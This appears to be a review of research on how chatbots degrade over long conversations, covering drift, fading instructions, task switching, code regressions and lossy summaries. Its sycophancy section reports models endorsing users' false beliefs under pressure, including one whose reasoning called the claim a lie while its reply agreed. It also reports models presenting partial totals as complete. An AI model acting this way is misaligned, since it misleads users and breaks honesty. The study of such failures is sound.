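Being good at a task only partly protects a model from being misled by earlier wrong replies. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles with and without two wrong replies already in the conversation. GPT-4.1's success on a puzzle without the wrong replies was almost unrelated to its success with them (a correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so it tended to do well on the same puzzles in both conditions.

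Reasoning before answering may help more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models, including large ones, made more errors late in a long task if the context contained their earlier errors. Qwen3 models stopped doing this when they reasoned first, even if every earlier answer was wrong. In the video study, o3, which also reasons first, lost the least of 18 models when the clues came one at a time. But GPT-5.2 was also reasoning in the WildChat conversations, and Claude still flagged 14.3% of its replies. A reasoning model can recheck a sum more easily than it can notice that it has misunderstood what the user wants.

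Training can also weaken the habit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer at the end of a sharded conversation as it would if given the full request at once. Its score on sharded maths problems rose from 65.9 to 82.5, while its score on full requests stayed at 90.2. The training used only maths, but the model also improved on the other five tasks.

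### When new code breaks old code

In programming chats, the chatbot's earlier replies often contain the code the user wants to change. For example, a user who asks for a faster version of a program needs the chatbot to start from the version it has already written. Ma, Huang and colleagues tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, keep such a program working as it changes in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026).

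The researchers began with 542 short Python tasks that came with tests. In the first message, they asked the model to write the function. In seven more, they asked it to reject invalid input, accept more kinds of input, store results for reuse, add a feature, reorganise the code, record statistics and speed it up, while keeping everything that already worked. They reran the original tests after each reply.

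In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the model's work passed fewer tests at the end than after its first reply. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. For five of the six models, the biggest drop came at the second or third message, too early for a long context to be the main cause.

Four of the researchers labelled 384 of the failures by hand. They attributed 55.7% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and only 21.1% to forgetting. Another 12.5% had been wrong from the first reply, and most of the rest involved code that had become too complicated. The most common conflict was a new safety check that rejected valid input. For example, a function that should return zero for an empty list might now report an error.

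These failures differ from the pollution in the sharded test because the old code was correct and visible to the chatbot, but the new code conflicted with it. Removing the earlier replies would have made things worse, because the user's messages never contained the program.

Reminding the model of earlier requirements helped only a little, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem. A recap before each request raised Llama's final pass rate from 31.6% to 35.8%. Running the tests after every reply, and giving the model one more try from the last working version when the results got worse, raised it to 47.3%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 75.8% to 80.1% with recaps and to 87.9% with the tests. However, its first replies happened to score about 3.5 points higher in the recap runs, which could account for most of the apparent gain from recaps. The testing method also had an advantage, because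 it used the same tests that decided the final score.

Every task got the same seven follow-up requests, whether or not they suited it. One was to accept numbers written as text and convert them, which could easily break a function meant to work on text. The requests themselves may therefore have caused some of the lost behaviour. Ma and colleagues also tested only older models, not the current leading ones.

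## Why replies go off topic and instructions fade

A chatbot sometimes gives a good answer to a question the user didn't ask. Suppose the traveller with the 900-euro budget opens the chat by explaining that the trip is to Naples, for a cousin's wedding. Over the next forty messages, the chat fills up with hotels, pizzerias, a boat trip and a day-by-day itinerary. The traveller then turns to the visa application, which requires a letter to the consulate. The conversation can now go off course in four ways:

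- A word such as "it" points to the wrong thing. The traveller reads the letter and writes "Can you make it shorter?", and the chatbot cuts a day from the itinerary.
- Material from the finished task gets into the new one. The letter tells the consulate about the pizzerias, in the cheerful tone of the itinerary.
- The message that set the goal is gone. The application has dropped it, or a summary has shortened it to "trip to Naples", so the letter gives tourism as the purpose of the visit.
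- The subject changes without notice. The traveller asks "How much money do I need per day?", meaning the amount the consulate expects applicants to have, and the chatbot adds up meals and bus tickets.

If the first message is gone, the model has no information about the wedding. In the other three cases it has the text it needs, although the question about money is vague enough that a person might misread it too. The cause is often unclear from the reply alone. For example, a letter that gives tourism as the purpose could result from a missing first message or from forty messages about sightseeing.

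### Switching tasks

Most experiments on this problem have looked at material left over from a finished task. In an early one, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (*LLM Task Interference*, 2024) gave models six examples of one task, such as summarising news, and then a question from a different task. They supplied the correct answers to the examples, so the models had no mistakes of their own to copy. The table shows how accuracy on algebra questions changed compared with an empty chat.

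| Six earlier examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | −8% | −10% | −19% | −23% |
| Questions about tweets | −8% | −14% | −12% | −8% |
| Film reviews | −9% | +2% | −13% | +12% |
| Algebra (no switch) | 0% | +16% | −1% | +33% |

Some of these changes are within the margin of error, including the 10% drop for GPT-3.5, which has a margin of 11. When the final task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the earlier task made little difference. The researchers expected bigger losses when the two tasks were less alike, but found only a weak link.

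They also measured how much the history changed a model's answer, whether or not the answer got worse:

τ = average of ln [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | history, question) ]

τ measures how much less likely the conversation history makes the answer the model would give in an empty chat. If τ is 0, the history has no effect. After film reviews, Llama's τ on algebra was 9.9, making its original answer about 20,000 times less likely. A high τ doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because a model can word an answer quite differently and still be right. Llama's highest τ, 31.5, came after algebra examples, when its accuracy barely changed.

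*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) tested task switches involving images. After five text-only examples, four models scored 19% to 43% lower on image tasks than they did after five examples of the same image task. When the models switched from image examples to text tasks, their scores fell by only 1% to 8%. Part of the loss arises because the comparison chats gave the models five worked examples of the task they had to do. Changing the kind of reasoning required did no measurable harm. Newer models can still have trouble with switches, as GPT-5.5 did on maths in the tests by Tack and colleagues described earlier.

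Earlier messages can also make replies better. In the algebra row of the table, six solved problems raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Mistral considerably. The visa letter needs the travel dates, the hotel's address and the wedding from the earlier planning. A chatbot that ignored everything before the change of task would write a worse letter than one that mentioned an irrelevant pizzeria.

### Noticing that the subject has changed

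The model therefore has to detect the change of subject and work out which earlier messages still matter. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in ten models by joining the openings of unrelated conversations. At each user message, the model had to label the subject as new or continuing and list the relevant earlier turns. When the message began a new conversation, the correct list was empty.

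The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of real changes a model caught with the share of its reported changes that were real. A perfect score is 1. In question-and-answer chats, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.94, GPT-4o 0.70 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.62. In casual conversation, even o3 scored only 0.76. Most models were also worse at spotting changes that came later in the chat.

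Some models detected a change of subject but still listed old messages as relevant. Llama did this in most cases. In casual chats, a phrase announcing the change raised Llama's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.77, but it still listed old messages at 93% of the changes, down from 95%. The same phrase improved both measures for o3.

The study didn't test whether the final answers got worse. Its changes of subject were also more complete than most real ones, since nothing before the change was relevant after it. With the visa letter, the model has to use the dates and ignore the pizzerias, which is probably harder than recognising a complete change of subject.

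### Does drift keep growing?

Researchers use "drift" for a gradual movement away from the user's goal or instructions. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off rather than getting worse with every message.

They compared small models with GPT-4.1, which they treated as a stand-in for a model that stays on task. At each turn, both models read the same conversation, and the researchers measured how far apart their predictions for the next tokens were:

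D = Σ q(y) ln [ q(y) / p(y) ]

Here *q* is the probability the tested model gives a token *y*, and *p* is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it. If *p* and *q* are always equal, D is 0. In one test, the models rewrote a passage eight times as three formal bullet points, while the user asked for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote. In the other, they played customers who wanted to exchange a purchase or book a flight.

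D went up and down but didn't keep rising. To estimate where it would settle, the researchers fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(next turn) − D(this turn) = *a* + *b* × D(this turn)

If *b* is negative, D tends to fall after high values. The change is zero when D equals −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so this value of D is about 20.4.

The researchers interpret the negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards this level. But the line implies that a model's distance from its level is multiplied by 1 + *b* at each turn. When *b* is −1, the distance drops to zero in one turn, so each turn is unrelated to the last. Random values scattered around a fixed average would give the same result. The estimates without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, so they show that drift wasn't building up but not that anything was correcting it.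 Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit. With reminders of the goal, Llama-3.1-8B's *b* was −2.44, which would mean that the swings kept growing and the model never settled.

In the customer tests, reminders lowered average divergence (D) by 6% to 12% and raised another language model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. But in the fitted statistical model, the divergence level for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, contrary to the paper's claim of a consistent fall. D is also a flawed measure of drift, because two different language models would word their replies differently even if both stayed on task.

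Drift can also level off at very low accuracy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models had an accuracy of about 0.6 over the first five turns, but about 0.1 after turn 20. In conversations where the questions never got harder, accuracy was still only 0.10 to 0.14 over turns 21 to 100. When a verified summary replaced the full history, the models scored 0.82 to 0.86 on the same kind of conversation, so the questions weren't too hard for them.

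### Instructions that stop working

Some instructions, such as "keep your answers under 100 words", are meant to apply to every later reply. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether models keep following such instructions. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction.

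Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted from their instructions within the eight rounds. Llama also began to follow the instruction given to the other chatbot, whose messages were full of examples of it.

The researchers suspected that instructions fade because the model pays less attention to the system prompt. In one attention head of a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed about level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. If the head had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, that share would have fallen steadily with each new token. The researchers showed only that attention and instruction-following declined together, and they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

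*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models in 50-turn conversations. Simulated users asked everyday questions and gave standing instructions taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". A reply passed only if it followed every instruction in force. The table shows how far the pass rate fell between the first turn and the last.

| Instructions | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best |
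| --- | --- | --- |
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The 63% overstates the effect of time, because replies had to follow one instruction at the start and three at the end. But even with three instructions to follow, models did worse if they had received them one at a time than if they had received all three at the start. They have similar trouble with requests that arrive in pieces.

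When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, the pass rate returned to about where it had started, even at turn 41, so the length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation. However, the models then tended to lapse faster than they had the first time. Ten of the 11 models have openly available weights, and the test didn't include the leading models of late 2026.

A model may not follow an instruction even when every input includes it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that adds standing instructions to every input, separately from old replies. In its worked example, the user wants every reply to begin with the letter *r*. The system failed to do this at turn 4 but followed the instruction again at turn 10. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests obedience separately from memory, examining whether a constraint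 that a model remembers still governs its replies when the user applies ordinary social pressure.

### Changes in manner

A chatbot's tone and character can drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions. Some drifted from their usual manner almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Neither a model's maker nor whether it reasons before answering predicted how much it drifted.

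The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used three models' internal activity to measure how close they stayed to their normal assistant character. All three moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Llama 3.3 70B was most stable in writing tasks. Gemma 2 27B drifted somewhat even in those, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices.

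A chatbot's manner can also persist after the mood of a conversation has changed. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), the user's messages became more personal up to the seventh turn and then returned to small talk. At the seventh turn, the chatbot's replies differed from those in an all-small-talk conversation on 38 measures. Four turns later, 30 of those differences were still detectable, though shrinking. The researchers couldn't tell whether the personal messages in particular caused this or the recent history in general.

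Some drift is a return towards a model's default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models told to play a character gradually lost it in this way, and their replies became safer. This is a problem for someone writing a villain, but it could protect a user whose chosen character encourages harmful behaviour.

### Agreeing too much

Sycophancy is flattery or excessive agreement with the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a long history encourages it. In the study, 38 US college students each kept one continuous conversation with a chatbot for two weeks. The conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

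The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had judged that the writer was in the wrong each time. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's conversation, or with a memory profile, a set of facts about the student drawn from that conversation.

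| Model | Sycophantic with no history | Change with the conversation, in points | Change with a memory profile, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Much of the conversation's effect may have had nothing to do with the student. Unrelated conversations of the same length, written by a chatbot, raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of their larger effect. Llama's results are the least reliable because 38% of the students' conversations made the model produce nonsense, and Jain and colleagues had to exclude them.

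The students also rated explanations of political topics from two of the models. Giving a model a student's own history made its explanations match that student's views more closely only when the model could accurately infer those views from the history.

Chatbots are more likely to agree with a user who keeps insisting. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user defended a false belief for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. By the fifth turn, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false belief in 25% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 42% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%. By the 25th, the figures were 65%, 74% and 97%. They include a few cases in which the model didn't have the right answer to begin with.

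These totals can only rise, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave in. Counting only the conversations still going is a better check on whether resistance weakens. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in during 25% of these in the first five turns and 27% in the next five, then 15%, 11% and 17% in the later blocks. Its resistance didn't weaken with length, and longer arguments mainly gave it more chances to give in. However, the conversations about the false beliefs it accepted most readily had probably ended before the later blocks.

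Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, so forgetting doesn't explain most of these failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning described this as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply contained no correction.

Shorter tests also find more sycophancy after the first reply. In the five-turn conversations of *FIGS* (2026), 6% of the failures came in the first reply and 31% in the last, but the user's pressure also increased during the conversation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 7.0% of multi-turn replies to medical questions, compared with 2.5% of single-turn replies. The multi-turn rate varied more between models, from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a DeepSeek model.

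### Current models in real conversations

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on real conversations from WildChat, checking for flattery, agreement with mistaken claims, and related behaviour such as claiming to have feelings or trying to prolong the chat. The main test used 969 opening messages. In a second test, each model replied to every user message in 229 conversations of two to five turns, with ChatGPT's original replies as the history.

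Grok-4.7 had the lowest failure rate in both tests, failing 13.8% of the checks on opening messages and 20.1% in the longer conversations. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 19.2% and 24.0%.

The higher rates don't establish that the models behaved worse as the conversations went on, partly because a model failed a check in the longer conversations if any of its replies broke the rule, which gave it several chances to fail. If Grok broke a given rule in 13.8% of replies, independently each time, it would fail the check in 25.7% of two-reply conversations (1 − 0.862²), more than the 20.1% it actually failed. The researchers had also picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule, so the sample isn't typical.

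The same counting method applies to every model, so it is less likely to explain the changes in ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users more and used more artificially casual language. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from fourth to fifth. The evidence on flattery is weaker than the rest, because the judging model's assessments of flattery matched those of human annotators only 70% of the time.

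## What is lost when a conversation is summarised or stored as memory

After compaction, the chatbot works from a summary of the earlier messages. If a user mentioned going to Naples for a cousin's wedding and the summary includes only "trip to Naples", the model has no record of the wedding unless the application also retrieves the original message.

### How compaction works

Anthropic offers developers a version that runs on its own servers. Anthropic's *Compaction* and AWS's *Compaction*, from the Amazon cloud service that also sells access to Claude, describe these steps:

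1. The service counts the tokens in the input. Compaction starts when the count passes a threshold, which is 150,000 by default and can't be lower than 50,000.
2. Claude receives the conversation so far, with an instruction to summarise it.
3. Claude writes a summary, and the service stores it in a "compaction block".
4. The service drops every message before that block from the model's input.
5. Claude replies using the system instructions, the summary and any messages that come after it.

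Claude's default instruction for summarising a conversation is to write down "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention constraints, exact figures or rejected options, so Claude has to judge which of these will matter without knowing what the user will ask next. Developers can replace the instruction with their own, for example to preserve code and technical decisions.

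In a sample usage record from AWS, Claude reads 180,000 tokens and writes a 3,500-token summary, less than 2% of the original length. This method of summarising keeps recent messages word for word only if the developer pauses the process and adds them back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer method, in which the developer decides when to summarise and can keep the last few turns unchanged.

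### Who can read the summary

OpenAI offers developers a similar service, which runs at a threshold or on request. It returns an encrypted item, sometimes along with parts of the original conversation. The item is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can't read it to check whether the budget survived.

Anthropic's summaries are readable, but those from the newer method carry a digital signature, and the service rejects any that someone has altered. A developer who spots a mistake has to request a new summary or add a message correcting the mistake.

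| Service | What starts compaction | Who can read the summary | Who can edit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude app, paid plans | Nearing the window's limit | No access described; users see a notice | No control described |
| Claude for developers, newer method | The developer's request | The developer | Nobody |
| OpenAI for developers | A threshold or the developer's request | Nobody | Nobody |
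| Dartmouth Chat | A threshold set by the user, or the user's request | The user | The user |

*Chat Compaction*, from Dartmouth, a US college that runs its own chat service, shows that an application can give ordinary users this control. Claude's app does much less. Anthropic tells users that compaction lets most conversations continue indefinitely and uses more of their usage limit, but describes no way to inspect the summary. OpenAI's guide doesn't cover the ChatGPT app.

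Compaction also has to happen before the conversation outgrows the context window. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* warns developers that compaction can't shorten a request that is already too long, because the model has to read the conversation to summarise it. Google's *Session compacting with the Prompt API* tells developers who use the language model in Chrome how to summarise each message and start a new session from the summaries. If the developer does nothing, the browser silently discards old messages.

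### From three requirements to "an affordable database"

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants a booking system and opens a chat with "Use PostgreSQL, no cloud services, budget under 5,000 euros." PostgreSQL is a free database program that the clinic's technician already knows. The manager rules out cloud services because patient records must stay in the building. After a long discussion of appointments, the application compacts the chat into a summary that reduces the requirements to "wants an affordable database".

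The next few replies may be fine. If the manager asks what a database index is, the answer will be the same as before. But if the manager asks which program to install, the chatbot may well recommend MySQL instead of PostgreSQL. It may suggest cloud storage for nightly backups, and it can't tell that a 6,200-euro server is over budget. The manager can still scroll up and read all three requirements, so the chatbot will seem careless.

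Summaries can introduce several kinds of error:

| Error | What the summary contains | What can go wrong later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped constraint | Nothing about cloud services | The chatbot suggests cloud backups |
| Blurred value | "Affordable" instead of "under 5,000 euros" | It can't judge the 6,200-euro server |
| Lost reason | "No cloud services", but nothing about patient records | It can't tell that an online page of opening hours would be harmless |
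| Old decision kept as current | One server, although the manager has since chosen two | It plans for one |
| Invented detail | "Expects 10,000 users", which nobody said | It recommends a bigger and more expensive machine |

*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) lists eight kinds of error. The list includes versions of most of the errors above, as well as reversed negation, as when "no cloud services" becomes "use cloud services", and rules attached to the wrong thing. It has no separate category for a lost reason, but reasons matter when circumstances change. If the clinic later got permission to store records elsewhere, a chatbot that knew the reason for the ban could point out that the ban might no longer apply.

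### Summarising the summary

When the chat fills up again, the model summarises the first summary and the messages since then. It no longer receives the manager's opening message. Three successive summaries might read:

1. "Clinic booking system. Wants an affordable database."
2. "Clinic booking system. Tables for patients and appointments are finished."
3. "Clinic is testing its booking system and wants text-message reminders."

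The first summary still gives the chatbot a reason to recommend cheap options, but the second doesn't, and the chatbot may then recommend an expensive reminder service that runs in the cloud.

Once a summary omits a requirement, later summaries can't restore it unless someone repeats it or newer messages imply it. For example, a later summary might recover the choice of PostgreSQL from code in the chat that uses it. A ban such as "no cloud services" leaves less evidence, because the subject may never come up again as long as the chatbot follows it.

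If each compaction keeps a given detail with probability *r*, the chance that the detail survives *k* compactions is *r*ᵏ. If *r* is 0.9, a detail has a 59% chance of surviving five compactions, and the chance that all three of the manager's requirements survive is 21% (0.9¹⁵). This assumes that the losses are independent and that nobody repeats a requirement. In practice, losses may slow, since a detail that stands out enough to survive one summary may also survive the next.

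### Can a poor memory be worse than none?

In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a model can correct a mistake after a short note has replaced the conversation. In one problem, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a correct total of $46. The opening message gives a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, so the model arrives at $55, and later messages repeat the wrong figure. A new session then starts with only a note about the old one, and the user writes that the pens subtotal is wrong. The model succeeds if it answers $46.

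Kwon compared three kinds of note at the same level of compression. A "lossy" note kept the $55 but not the prices, and a "source-first" note kept the quantities and prices but not the $55. A padded note added irrelevant text to the lossy one to make it at least as long as the source-first one. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the right total from the lossy or padded notes. From the source-first notes, Llama-3.1-8B recovered it in 99% of runs and Grok 4.3 in 100%.

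No model can recalculate a bill without the prices, as Kwon acknowledges. With a blank note, both models declined to answer every time, but with a lossy note they sometimes gave a wrong total. The table shows how six models responded to lossy notes.

| Model | Gave a wrong total when free to decline | Repeated the old total when required to give a number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 49% |
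| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

The last column matters for software that expects a number in every reply. When forced to answer from a blank note, the models were still usually wrong, but none gave the old total. In that setting, the lossy note made their wrong answers consistent, which could make them more believable, without reducing the number of right answers.

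Results on real dialogue were mixed. On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and restaurant bookings, Llama gave a wrong time in 27% of cases when the note contained no time and 59% when it contained a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0% to 49%, although it marked the time as unverified in every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 0%.

The study's own logic puzzles contradict Kwon's claim that a lossy memory is never better than an empty one. The lossy note in these puzzles still contained a clue, and Grok found the right answer in 42% to 50% of runs with it, compared with 12% when it had only a list of possible answers. In ten cases where Llama had made the original arithmetic mistake itself, it declined to answer every time.

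A memory can therefore be worse than none if it keeps a wrong answer but drops the information needed to check it, and the model answers anyway. The memory "Wants an affordable database" is vague but true, so these results don't show that the clinic would be better off without it. It might still do harm by making the chatbot less likely to ask about requirements, but Kwon didn't test that.

The lossy notes also lost more information than many real summaries do. Kwon tested the summary feature of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the summaries and answered the questions, it recovered the right total in 38% of runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries, Llama recovered it in 88%. Sonnet doing both jobs recovered it in 91%, and an instruction to keep the facts behind the answer raised that to 100%.

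Another experiment varied the space available for the summary. In simulated sessions of about 25 turns, a sum of money depended on a dull rule, such as an exemption. Llama summarised each session, and GPT-4o-mini had to use the summary to correct the answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 46% to zero as the space shrank. When Llama was told to keep whatever was needed for the calculation, the rate stayed between 56% and 82%.

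Kwon then tested repeated compression. Models kept a running total over eight purchases, carrying only a note of at most 200 characters from one step to the next. When Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the first step, Llama got an average of 7.3 of the eight totals wrong, and Sonnet got 7.0 wrong. Without the planted mistake, neither got any wrong, so the repeated compression spread an error but didn't create any. Keeping the prices in the note let the models correct the total until the list no longer fit, and by the eighth purchase neither model could correct it. Real summaries are far longer than 200 characters, so they should keep the details needed to correct errors for longer, but a project can also involve many more facts than a shopping list.

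### Checking that requirements survive

Trukhina and Vashkelis propose Context Codec, a method that records a conversation's commitments separately instead of in a free-form summary. A commitment is anything that could make a later reply right or wrong, such as a goal, a constraint or a decision. The record for "no cloud services" would identify it as a constraint, set cloud services to "not allowed", and state how binding the rule is, where it applies and which message it came from. It would also include scores for confidence in the record and for the harm that losing it would do.

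The method works as follows:

1. A model, a set of rules or both extract the commitments from the conversation.
2. The system puts them in a standard form, so that "no cloud" and "don't use cloud services" match, and marks decisions that the user has since changed.
3. It ranks the commitments and writes the most important ones into a compact summary.
4. It reconstructs the commitments from the summary and compares them with the original list.
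5. If an important one is missing, it adds the original message, allows a longer summary or leaves the conversation uncompacted.

The main measure is the share of important commitments that someone can recover from the summary:

recall = important commitments recovered / all important commitments

"Wants an affordable database" would score 0 out of 3. The comparison in step 4 can't catch a requirement that the system failed to extract in step 1, and the researchers identify extraction as the main weakness.

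The researchers' only test used five short prompts and chat histories, each with 12 to 15 commitments. Free prose kept 61% of the important commitments on average, while structured prose, JSON (a data format) and the researchers' own notation kept all of them. But the free prose averaged only 28 tokens, compared with 66 for structured prose and 71 for the researchers' notation, so its brevity may explain much of the loss. The researchers also chose the commitments, wrote every version and scored the results themselves. They proposed having an independent model reconstruct the commitments but didn't run that test.

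The originals were only 68 to 131 tokens long, so the results are weak evidence about a conversation of 150,000 tokens. The researchers describe their notation as slightly more compact on average than structured prose, but by their averages it was less compact. A carefully organised summary in ordinary language did as well as the notation in this small test.

Kwon tested a simpler safeguard, a line in the note stating how many items from the original list it contained. Without the line, when a list of purchases was too long for the note, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and presented the result as the full total in all 96 runs. With the line, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 runs. Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 6 of 96. The line is easy to add for a list of purchases, but counting the requirements in a conversation means identifying them first.

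### When a shorter context helps

Despite these losses, compaction can improve replies. Anthropic recommends it partly because models have trouble staying focused on a long history, even before the window is full. Results for the verified summaries in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* and the one-sentence reply summaries that Huang and colleagues tested also suggest that summarising can help, although an automatic summary may not work as well as a verified one.

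Some of the benefit comes from removing misleading text. In Kwon's arithmetic test, Llama recovered the right total in 61% of runs when the note contained the prices, the false subtotal and the wrong total, and in 99% when a shorter note contained only the quantities and prices. Grok, the stronger model, succeeded every time with either note.

On OpenAI's forum, *Feature request* makes a similar case for compacting long ChatGPT conversations into new ones. The post argues that length matters less than outdated material that remains after the user has moved on. It proposes an editable summary with separate parts for current, superseded and invalid information. This could keep the model from treating an old decision as current, and the user could correct anything the model put in the wrong part.

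Shorter contexts also cost less. In the AWS example, Claude read 180,000 tokens to write the summary, and the reply after compaction starts from 23,000. The developer has to pay for the summary, and the next request may not be able to use the cache, but every later request contains much less text.

### Memory between chats

A chatbot's memory feature must similarly select which details to keep over months. If it stores only "wants an affordable database", the clinic's next chat will be missing the same details from the start.

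According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can draw on saved memories, a memory summary, past chats, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so a mistaken detail can remain after the chat is deleted.

At first, ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, and usually only after a clear cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI acknowledges that such memories go out of date. In April 2025 it introduced "dreaming", a background process that selects information from past chats. ChatGPT still doesn't remember every detail of those chats, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember.

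Some people used saved memories as fixed instructions. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user calls them "a lightweight configuration layer" and describes replacing them with a memory summary as very disruptive. A summary may keep an instruction's general meaning but lose the exact wording the user relied on. The thread can't show how often this happens.

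OpenAI's own tests show large improvements between 2025 and 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these scores:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Even after these gains, the score for following preferences leaves plenty of room for a chatbot to ignore what a user has told it.

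Storing a detail doesn't help if the search fails to find it. Kwon tested a simple search that retrieved the four messages most similar to the user's correction. Both Claude models recovered the right total in 7% of runs, because the prices appeared only once while many messages repeated the wrong total. In a smaller test, searching for the prices directly made little difference (9% of runs compared with 6%).

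Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts and retrieves them later, did little better, at 9% to 12%. Its memories contained an average of 38 numbers that weren't in the original conversation. Some were correctly calculated and others were invented, and the prices were hard to find among them. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Llama-3.1-8B to write the memories produced even more invented figures. Both tests used the software's default settings, and a system designed for this task might do better.

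*DIALONG* (Bianchi, Aslan and Saito, 2026), a test of memory in long dialogues, separates recall within the context window from recall beyond it. The researchers had GPT-4 lengthen conversations written by people, which gave 100 dialogues of about 3,700 tokens, each in four sessions. A model read one or more sessions and labelled 40 statements about a session as true, false or unsure. When the text exceeded a window of about 4,000 tokens, the researchers removed the earliest text, as a simple chat application would.

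GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well while the relevant session was in the context window, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the session was no longer there. GPT-4 often indicated that it couldn't answer. Adding a memory system to GPT-3.5 made the drop much smaller, but the system still lost some facts.

DiaLong appeared in 2026 but tests only models from 2023 or earlier, and its dialogues would fit easily into the context windows of most current products. The histories in LongMemEval, the benchmark Chroma used, are about 30 times as long. DiaLong also tests only whether a fact appeared in a session, so a memory system could score perfectly and still give the traveller's old budget of 1,500 euros as the current one.

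## Whether restating, summarising and starting again work

People who restate a request, carry a summary into a new chat or start over rarely find out whether it helped, because they see only one version of the conversation. Researchers can run the same conversation with and without these workarounds, but in nearly all their tests a language model simulates the user.

### Restating every detail

Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of restating in their sharded test, where a simulated user gives a request one detail at a time. In Recap, the user adds a final message listing every detail, and the model gets one more attempt. In Snowball, the user repeats all the earlier details along with each new one. The table shows average scores on programming, database, software-command and maths tasks for two OpenAI models, both now old.

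| Model | Full request at once | One detail at a time | Snowball | Recap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
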